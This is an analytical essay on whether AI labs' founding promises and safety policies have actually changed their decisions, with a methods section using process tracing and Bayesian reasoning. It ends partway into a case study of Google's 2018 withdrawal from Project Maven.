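# When Founding Commitments Have Constrained AI Labs' Decisions

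## What AI labs promised at the start

Several AI labs (the companies and research groups that train the most capable artificial intelligence models) began with public promises, for instance to work for the benefit of all humanity or to keep their systems out of weapons. Such a promise is a founding commitment if the founders made it at the outset, or if the lab later wrote it into its charter, corporate structure or standing principles.

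A common view, the erosion account, is that these promises weaken as labs need more capital and face stronger competitors. Some well-known decisions seem to contradict it. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that the US Defense Department wanted. People disagree about what each decision proves, because a lab can also hold back for fear of bad press or because a product does not yet work. Judging the decisions starts with knowing what the labs promised in writing, when they did so, and whether anyone could hold them to it.

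### OpenAI's announcement and Charter

On December 11, 2015, a group of researchers and technology investors announced OpenAI, a nonprofit research company. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). As a nonprofit, it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". The founders also promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and to share any patents with the world. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. They and the other donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

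One sentence of that announcement has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the day it came out, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words a day later. On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "as possible". The edit removed the sentence's only reference to safety, and readers can't tell from the current page that it was ever there, though someone at the company may simply have been tidying a clumsy phrase.

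The second founding text is the Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. In it, OpenAI defined its mission as making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it meant highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", the founders wrote, and they promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit.

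The Charter also revised the 2015 promise of openness. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it now expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and expected sharing safety and policy research to become more important. Within three years, the lab had replaced a founding promise of openness with one that favored publishing less, so a decision to withhold a model could be judged as breaking the 2015 promise or as keeping the Charter's.

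In its charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI to qualify.

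People could later cite other lines of the Charter to justify raising more money or training a bigger model. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and it argued that a lab had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind, a London lab that Demis Hassabis co-founded and still runs, obtained its promise from Google in a private deal. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, according to the report *DeepMind and Google*. The two sides did not publish their contract, so the evidence for its terms comes from later recollections. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* cites an interview in which Alan Eustace, a former senior vice president of Google, indicated that Hassabis accepted the offer on the understanding that the firm would take an ethical approach to AI. The 2026 essay *Demis Hassabis on the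 New Coming Age* is more specific, saying that Google has since opened its models to the US military for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons, and that Hassabis sold on condition that it would not.

Eustace was an executive at the buyer and had no obvious reason to invent a constraint on his own employer. But "an ethical approach" is much vaguer than a ban on military use, and the claim of a ban comes from a commentator writing twelve years later. Hassabis very probably asked for limits, but it is much less certain how precise they were or whether they were legally binding.

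### Anthropic's purpose and its trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding documents also name a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the company's governance, calls this form only the first step.

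Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains why the company added a trust to its benefit corporation structure. In an ordinary corporation, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so every form of accountability pushes the directors toward financial returns. A benefit corporation's directors are allowed to weigh the public interest, but only the stockholders can reward or punish them for how they do it. The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, rising to a majority of the board within four years. The company's 2021 investment documents already included an early version of this arrangement.

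Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business. The company had rarer decisions in mind, such as whether its leaders would check a new model for catastrophic risks before rushing it to market.

The trust got its board majority on time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors most of the board's seats. One of the trust's directors resigned a month later, and the trust had still not filled the vacancy when loops (2026) reviewed the company's certificate of incorporation that October for *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, with Anthropic's chief executive breaking ties.

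The balance of power shifted again when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single share, held by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. While that share lasts, buyers of ordinary shares cannot outvote the founders, which protects the mission from impatient investors but makes it depend heavily on seven people. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the arrangement, while the trust's share has no end date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which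 he judges a good governance body rather than a safety body.

### Two later promises

Google's AI Principles of 2018 and Anthropic's safety policy of 2023 belong with the founding texts, although both came after the companies were founded, because each was a standing public promise made before most of the decisions it was later supposed to govern. Google was twenty years old when it published its principles in response to protests over its military contract. Anthropic was two years old when it published rules that tied stronger safeguards, or a halt, to dangerous model capabilities. Both documents are also far more specific than the founding texts, so violations are easier to identify. It is fairly easy to show that a company has sold a weapon it promised not to build or released a model without the safeguards it listed, but hard to show that it has failed to benefit humanity.

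### Who can enforce what

A charity's mission has the most legal weight. The founders state the charity's purpose in the certificate of incorporation they file with a US state to create it, and the directors must use its money and property for that purpose. Ordinary members of the public cannot sue if the directors stray, so enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. For OpenAI, those are the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reached an agreement with the company when it restructured in 2025. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Harvard law professor Jesse Fried as saying that OpenAI's nonprofit is still under a mandate from the attorneys general to focus on safety and security.

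Donors have much less power. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman for breach of charitable trust, claiming they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. The trial lasted three weeks. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the limit was three years and that the judge agreed with the jurors. The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.

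A public benefit corporation's purpose binds its directors more loosely. They must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Delaware's statute gives them wide discretion. A director who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The customers, neighbors and future generations whom the purpose mentions cannot sue. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty could lead some investors to value Anthropic's stock at a discount.

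Anthropic's trust gives trustees the power to replace directors who neglect the company's purpose. Its weak point is that, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, large enough supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried sees this as a virtue, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid reckless moves. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same provision as a reason for doubt, arguing that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Only the company and long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust, so the public cannot hold the trustees to their task. In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still private, so outsiders could not check how large a majority it would take to end the arrangement.

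In corporate law, "charter" usually means the certificate of incorporation, which is legally binding, but OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles on a website that the company can rewrite without asking anyone. The Charter describes a fiduciary duty to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and it has force because that person, or someone acting for them, can go to court, which humanity cannot do. Where the Charter overlaps with the nonprofit's legal purpose, an attorney general may have something to enforce, but nobody could sue OpenAI simply for failing to stop competing with a rival and assist it.

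Company principles such as Google's have the same standing. If managers ignore them, employees can protest, journalists can embarrass the company, and customers can leave, but a court has little basis to intervene. This changes when the company copies a limit into a contract. A use limit, meaning a term or policy that forbids customers certain uses of a model, binds a customer who has signed it, and the lab can sue or cut off access if the customer breaks it. DeepMind's reported conditions would have been binding in the same way if they were in the sale contract, but the people entitled to complain about a breach had become Google employees.

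### The erosion account

The argument that OpenAI's founding commitments have eroded starts with its need for money. Its founders thought in 2015 that $1 billion would last for years. By 2019 OpenAI said it needed to invest billions in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise such sums while serving its mission. It created a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited that cap and the promise to assist a rival as safeguards against a reckless race. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) left out the promise to assist and wrote that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further. The mission statement has also become shorter. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times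 in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) noted that the word "safely" had been removed, and in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) showed that the 2024 version was a single sentence that didn't mention safety.

There is similar evidence for the other labs. The researcher Alex Turner resigned in 2026 after failing to stop Google from accepting the Defense Department's terms. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, and Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter add that the people a company appoints to guard its mission tend to lose when they use their power. They cite the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors refused in 2021 to renew an Israeli licensee's contract. The parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at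 OpenAI, where Altman returned within days of his dismissal and the directors who cared most about safety left. If he is right, even a promise that holds once may be weaker afterwards. However, most of this evidence concerns wording, legal structure and contracts that the labs accepted, and Fried thinks the loss of "safely" matters little while the attorneys general keep their authority. A promise that OpenAI or Google dropped in 2025 could still have stopped a sale or a launch in 2018. The erosion account faces a serious challenge only if a lab gave up something it wanted because of its promise, while investors and rivals were pressing it to go ahead.

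## How to tell whether a promise changed a decision

A lab can keep a promise that has no effect on its decisions. For example, a company that bans weapons work keeps its promise when it turns down a weapons contract that would have lost money, but it would have turned the contract down without the ban. A decision counts as commitment-driven restraint only if the same lab, with the same customers, rivals and staff, would have decided differently had it never made the promise.

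Political scientists faced this problem when they studied treaties. Governments mostly obey the treaties they sign, but they may sign only what they already intend to do. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found this pattern for one article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, in which countries promise not to restrict everyday payments to other countries. Among the countries that eventually signed, the share with such restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed, so they were already behaving like signatories. Once von Stein's statistical model accounted for whatever led countries to sign, the promise itself seemed to have little effect. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputed the model and added that a treaty can attract countries already willing to comply and still constrain them afterwards.

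AI lab founders who dislike military work will probably write a ban on it and also refuse military contracts, and their dislike explains both. The ban could still matter years later, when some founders have left and the contracts are larger.

### Five other reasons to hold back

A lab that holds back may have any of five motives unrelated to a promise, and each would leave different traces.

| Motive | Why the lab holds back | What one would expect to see |
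|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | The deal would lose money or drive away better customers | The lab changes its mind when the price rises, and firms in the same position also decline |
| Reputation | Bad press would cost more than the deal brings in | The lab acts after the publicity starts and accepts similar work that the public does not hear about |
| Staff pressure | Researchers who are hard to replace threaten to leave | The decision follows petitions or resignations, and the lab concedes what employees asked for, whatever the promise says |
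| Legal risk | Lawyers expect lawsuits or fines | Firms under the same law act alike, and the restraint ends when the law changes or the customer agrees to cover the liability |
| Readiness | The product does not yet work well enough | Internal tests show errors, and the lab releases the product once it has fixed them |

Reputation and staff pressure are harder to separate from a promise than the other explanations, because a promise can work through them. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described costly signals as statements or actions where the sender loses something by backing down. One kind is "tying hands", or making a commitment in public so that breaking it is embarrassing. A lab that refuses a contract because journalists would accuse it of hypocrisy is worried about its reputation, but the accusation depends on the promise. The same goes for employees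 who joined because of the promise and threaten to quit when managers ignore it. In both cases the promise changed the decision. Reputation and staff pressure are rival explanations only to the extent that the press or the staff would have objected without the promise.

Motives can also be mixed. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest treating mixtures as separate hypotheses, such as "mostly the promise", "both about equally" and "mostly money". They admit that the boundaries are hard to draw, but using these hypotheses is still better than forcing a choice between pure principle and pure profit.

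### Hoops and smoking guns

Nobody can rerun a lab's decision without the promise. Historians and political scientists face the same problem with wars and elections. One of their methods is process tracing, which means looking within a single case for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. According to Mahoney, a political scientist, this method can establish that one event happened, that another followed it, and that the first caused the second.

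Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts evidence by how strongly it can confirm or eliminate an explanation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing weakens it only a little. Weaker clues, called straws in the wind, make an explanation slightly more or less likely. A single piece of evidence that confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others is rare in social science, though several weaker pieces together can come close.

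Collier illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone kills a racehorse trainer after a stable boy eats curry drugged with opium. Only a member of the trainer's household could have put curry on the menu to hide the taste. The main suspect, an outsider, therefore fails a hoop test, and Holmes can rule him out without knowing who did it.

Nina Tannenwald's research on nuclear weapons, which both papers discuss, is closer to the case of the labs. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in military crises after 1945, and Tannenwald attributed much of that restraint to a taboo. The rival explanations were that the United States feared retaliation or that the weapons had little military use. As with the labs, researchers knew the restraint had occurred and had to decide whether a norm or more self-interested reasons explained it.

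Fairfield and Charman consider Collier's categories unnecessary because evidence supports an explanation by degrees. For each piece of evidence, they would ask how likely one would be to find it if the explanation were true, and how likely if a rival explanation were true. The categories are still a convenient shorthand for evidence at the extremes.

### Six tests

1. The promise came before the decision. A rule that a lab writes after refusing a contract cannot have caused the refusal, so this is a hoop test. Passing it proves little, since a lab may write down what it already does, as von Stein's governments did.

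2. The wording covered the case. If the promise left the lab free to accept, something else stopped it. A promise as vague as benefiting humanity passes too easily. The wording must also come from the version in force on the day. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its February 2025 safety policy to having outsiders test its safeguards and weakened that commitment in August, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

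3. Keeping the promise was costly. This separates the promise from commercial interest, since a company looking only for profit would not choose the more expensive option. The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting the benefits of refusing, such as praise, recruits and customers who like a company with principles.

4. Similar firms without the promise acted otherwise. If every competitor also declined, the likely cause is something they shared, such as the law or the poor quality of the technology. This is the nearest thing to observing the lab without its promise, but it is imperfect, because firms that make promises may differ from the others in ways that also affect their decisions.

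5. Records from the time give the promise as the reason. An executive who refused for commercial reasons would still be happy to cite principle in a press release, so a public statement says little. Minutes, emails or testimony under oath are much stronger, especially if they show managers who wanted the deal and dropped it because of the promise. Evidence of that kind is the closest of the six to a smoking gun. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this source said X", rather than as X itself, and then asking whether the source would have said it anyway.

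6. The restraint outlasted the first pressure. A lab that was waiting for a better product will release it when it is ready, and one that feared bad press will relax when reporters move on. A promise should hold until the lab changes it. The pressure also grows, since, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, one lab that weakens its standards gives others a market incentive to follow. Failing this test does not show that the promise never mattered, because it may have changed the first decision and lost its force later.

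The first two tests can show that a promise did not change a decision, while the other four mostly make its influence more or less likely. For instance, giving up little to keep a promise does not rule out its influence, because a lab may still have kept it for its own sake.

### An invented example

In a made-up case, a lab bans customers from using its models to track individuals. Two years later it turns down a police contract that would have increased its revenue by a tenth. Before looking at the details, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the ban led to the refusal, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

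The observer then learns that a rival with no such ban took the contract, and obtains board minutes in which the sales director argues for accepting and loses because of the ban. The observer estimates a 60% chance of finding all this if the ban drove the refusal, and a 10% chance if something else did. The evidence is six times likelier in the first case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says to multiply the starting odds by that ratio:

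0.25 × 6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. The ban was an unlikely explanation before and is now the more probable one, but an observer who accepted it would still be wrong four times in ten.

Now suppose that the contract was worth almost nothing and the only evidence is a press release citing the ban. A lab that acted on its ban would very probably issue such a statement, say 90% of the time, but a lab that refused because the work was too small might well do the same, say 60% of the time. The ratio is only 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability that the lab acted on its ban rises from 20% to about 27%. Refusing a contract worth so little is therefore weak evidence that the ban mattered, even if the lab cites it.

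More evidence helps only if it is new. Suppose a former employee with no reason to flatter the company gives an account that is three times as likely if the promise changed the decision as if it didn't. The odds in the expensive case then rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. If the chief executive repeats the press release in an interview, the odds should barely change, because anyone who has read the release already expects it. Fairfield and Charman stress that the probability of each piece of evidence must take into account the evidence already counted.

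Fairfield and Charman also suggest measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, as sound is measured, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. They treat about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The invented board minutes and the rival's decision together come to less than 8 decibels, and the press release to less than 2. They warn that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" in qualitative research. The numbers are mainly useful for showing where two people disagree. One may think the minutes unremarkable, while the other may have started from a higher probability that the promise changed the decision.

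### Where to start

The starting probability, or prior, makes a large difference. With the same six-to-one evidence, a prior of 10% rises to 40%, and a prior of 25% rises to 67%. By default, Fairfield and Charman give every explanation an equal prior, which is about 17% each for the promise and five rival motives. But grouping the rivals together as "anything else" would give the promise 50%, so the answer depends on how the alternatives are grouped. Evidence about how AI companies treat their promises in general is a better guide to the prior.

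The most systematic count covers eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole group settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, with Apple lowest at 13%.

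The companies did best where keeping the promise was easy or profitable. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. The average for watermarking was 92%, mostly because many of the companies made no audio or image models to mark. On protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give 22.9% elsewhere in the paper, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks.) The White House had no way to check any of this, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require companies to report whether they changed their behavior because of the agreement. Their 53% figure measures visible compliance, so it may be too low for companies that keep security measures secret, and it does not show what the companies would have done without the agreement.

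Companies were no more reliable about a later promise to publish a safety policy. Sixteen companies made the promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, only twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025.

Publishing a policy does not stop a company from loosening it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these policies across twelve revisions by seven companies. Of about 540 commitments traced from the older versions, 306 changed in substance, and 75% of those became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That is roughly four in ten of all the commitments traced. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Language models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only human coder, but different models gave similar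 results for the direction of the changes.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The grades also measure how safe a company's practices are, so a company that promised nothing but took many precautions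 could do well.

These counts suggest that companies visibly keep about half of their promises, keep them more often when doing so takes little sacrifice, and often loosen the wording later. A promise that changes a decision at real sacrifice goes against all three tendencies, so a prior between 10% and 25% seems reasonable for a typical refusal. The invented observer's 20% is near the top of that range. The prior should be higher for a lab with a record of refusals that required large sacrifices, and lower for one that has recently rewritten its principles.

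### Decisions that leave no record

All of these estimates rest on what outsiders can see. A large public refusal makes the news, but hardly anyone hears about it when a salesperson tells a small customer that the policy forbids a project. Customers who have read the policy may never ask. These unreported cases could be the most common effect of a promise. Exceptions that managers grant in private and work under classified contracts can also break a promise without anyone outside noticing.

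The two omissions probably don't cancel out. A company gains goodwill by announcing a refusal but nothing by announcing an exception, so refusals are more likely to become public. Company reports have the same bias. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, relied on technology firms' own reports to assess whether they had kept their 2024 promises on election disinformation.

Watchdogs tend to underestimate how often promises change decisions, because they look for violations. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that companies seem to set commitments aside whenever they conflict with releasing a model. But a watchdog can easily miss a model that a company delayed without saying so.

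A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Zhu found that the companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted 64% of the substantive changes or mentioned them only in general terms. The figure was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research, for instance, had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The company changed the threshold to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer any intent to conceal, but unnoticed changes make a promise a weaker signal of commitment, because a company faces no penalty for backing down if nobody notices.

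The well-known refusals cannot show how often promises work. People remember them because the lab held back, and nobody has a list of the times a lab faced the same choice and quietly went ahead. But if at least one refusal passes the tests on its own evidence, it shows that a promise sometimes changes a decision.

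## Google leaves Project Maven, 2018

Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone project is the earliest of the well-known refusals. When Google took the work in 2017, it had no written rule about AI and weapons, only an old motto, "Don't be evil", and a habit of avoiding most defense contracts. Even so, people often remember the withdrawal as a company giving up military work on principle.

### What Project Maven did

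The Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to go through the footage first. Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the first goal was to detect and identify objects in as many as 38 categories, and that the system could also follow individuals as they came and went. The software marked points of interest, and an analyst interpreted them. The military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State by December 2017.

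Google worked on Project Maven's image recognition. A spokesperson said the company was supplying open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine learning software, for use on unclassified data, and that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, pointed out that some drones depend on this kind of analysis to identify human targets for missiles. Both descriptions can be true, because Google's tools could help someone decide where to fire even though they did not fire weapons themselves.

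### What Google hoped to earn

Google won its part of the project in September 2017 as a subcontractor through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia. The contract barred either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. When employees found out about the contract, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told them it was worth "only" $9 million.

The sales team had estimated a larger figure. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a September 2017 message in which Aileen Black, who led sales to the US government, valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept interpreted the $250 million as revenue for Google, but Black could have meant the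 program's entire budget.

Black also saw Maven as a way into a much bigger market. She called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google's rivals already had the security certificates that such work required. The Pentagon was now speeding up Google's certification, which Black described as "priceless". According to Quartz's summary of emails that the news site Gizmodo obtained, Google also pitched a more ambitious use of the drone software, a tool that would let users click on a building in a city and see everything associated with it.

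Executives knew the deal could embarrass them. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, called it "red meat to the media" and urged her colleagues to protect the division's image as a champion of "Humanistic AI". Black expected the news to leak and suggested announcing it on Google's own terms, but the company never did. In the messages that The Intercept quoted, the executives discuss how the contract would look, and nobody objects that Google had committed to staying out of such work.

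### Three months of protest

Early in 2018, before most of Google had heard of Maven, nine influential programmers in its cloud division refused to build an "air gap". This feature isolates one customer's data on its own hardware, and Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, postponed the feature. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), current and former employees considered the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests that followed.

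In late February, word of the contract spread on internal mailing lists, and on March 6 Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it. Greene and other managers defended the project, and the company held three town halls on the ethics of AI. At a weekly all-hands meeting, an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could tell management that the project was unacceptable. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question was itself a powerful voice. Kowitt (2019) comments in *Inside Google's Civil War* that such an answer might have been enough at another company.

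Employees had meanwhile written to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai: "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and announce that Google would never build "warfare technology". They invoked "Don't be evil" and argued that the contract put Google's reputation at risk and contradicted its core values. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers, when it became public on April 4.

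By May nearly 4,000 people had signed, equal to only about 5% of Google's full-time staff, and about a dozen were resigning. Some of them objected to any use of AI in drone warfare, while others complained mainly that executives had stopped listening. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they had realized "I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". More than 700 academics also called on Google to end the contract. The signature count eventually came close to 5,000, but in May Gizmodo judged that the protests had done little to change the company's position.

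### The announcement and the principles

On June 1, Greene told her division at its weekly meeting that the contract would run out in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven", she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces part of a Gizmodo report based on three people's accounts of the same meeting. They said Greene explained that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the contract when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. This is a paraphrase from unnamed sources, but it is still some of the best evidence of motive, because Greene had championed the deal and could have given the more flattering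 explanation that Google had reconsidered the ethics.

Google published its AI Principles on June 7, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons. On the same day, Greene gave a different account on Google's blog, writing that executives "saw the need for a set of principles" when they first considered the contract. She mentioned calls to cancel it but not the backlash. Her claim is plausible, since Fortune had reported in April that she regretted that the company had signed before it had internal guidelines. If it is true, Google's executives signed the contract without principles they already thought they needed.

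### Did the principles end the contract?

Greene announced the decision to give up Maven six days before Google's principles came out, although the usual story is that Google gave it up because it had adopted them. The principles therefore fail the first of the six tests, which requires the promise to precede the decision.

The draft principles may lend some support to the usual story. In March Google had said that it was developing "policies and safeguards" for machine learning, and in the last week of May it told the New York Times that the principles under development "precluded the use of A.I. in weaponry". The executives who dropped Maven therefore probably knew roughly what the principles would say, and may not have wanted to renew a contract that critics would cite against them within days.

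That argument explains the timing better than it explains the decision. Google had insisted all along that Maven was not weapons work, so its managers could have published a ban on weapons and still renewed the contract. The draft was partly a result of the protest. Google first mentioned it when the contract leaked, the signers had asked for a policy as well as a cancellation, and some of the employees who resigned were still waiting for it. The protest most likely led to both the nonrenewal and the principles.

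### Staff pressure and older values

If the principles did not end the contract, older commitments may have. Google had "historically avoided most military work", as Fortune put it, and *Negotiating 'Evil'* (Crofts and van Rijswijk, 2020) traces "Don't be evil" in the company's code of conduct back to 2000. There was also a written precedent. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind barred military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology. The Outline quoted that report and asked Google why it had no similar ban for Google Earth. The Times report is stronger evidence of the DeepMind ban than a commentator's claim from 2026, but the ban it describes covered only DeepMind's technology and left the rest of Google free to work for the Pentagon.

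Pichai's own explanation gives some support to the same view. "We don't run the company by referendum", he said at a conference later in 2018, adding that he had listened to the people who were building AI. By his account, he had taken expert advice and not given in to a petition. But those experts were also employees. Wakabayashi and Shane wrote that many of Google's top AI researchers feared the contract was a first step toward advanced weapons, and a company that wants to lead in AI has strong reasons to keep such people. Pichai also had an incentive to deny that a petition could overturn his decisions.

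Google's conduct fits its older values less well. If the motto had been guiding the executives, they could have applied it in September 2017, when they signed the contract, or during the months they spent defending it. Google's earlier avoidance of military work was also less complete than it sounded. Columbia Journalism Review cites the author Yasha Levine as saying that Google had been selling customized software to US intelligence agencies since 2003. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, led a Pentagon advisory board. From 2014 to 2017, Google owned Skybox, a satellite company that supplied images to the Naval Research Laboratory.

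The sequence of events and what people said at the time suggest that staff pressure led Google to leave. Google held its position through the first wave of bad press and gave way after the resignations. Wakabayashi and Shane reported that the company was "hoping to head off a rebellion". Demand for the work was not falling, since the Pentagon added $100 million to Project Maven a month after the news broke. The law and the state of the technology did not force Google out either, because Amazon had some Maven-related work and was openly willing to serve the military.

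The motto "Don't be evil" affected how employees reacted. Terry Winograd, a Stanford professor who had advised Google's co-founder Larry Page in graduate school, told Kowitt that the company had consciously cultivated an idealistic image, which made it "much more prone to this kind of uprising". Meredith Whittaker, who helped organize the protests, called the satisfaction of doing good one of the perks of working there. Some employees would have objected anyway, as workers at Microsoft and Salesforce did over their own companies' government contracts. But Google had recruited people with a promise about its character, and employees invoked that promise against management in a letter that thousands signed. The motto probably contributed to the decision by making the protest larger and harder to dismiss. It was too vague to have settled the matter without pressure from employees, because an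 executive could sincerely believe that helping analysts identify the right vehicle was good.

Staff pressure can restrain a company only while staff are able to apply it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer who quit over Maven as saying that Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing a new classified Pentagon contract, but Google went ahead with it. The 2026 outcome doesn't settle what drove the 2018 decision, because Google had also dropped its pledge on weapons by then.

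### What Google went on doing

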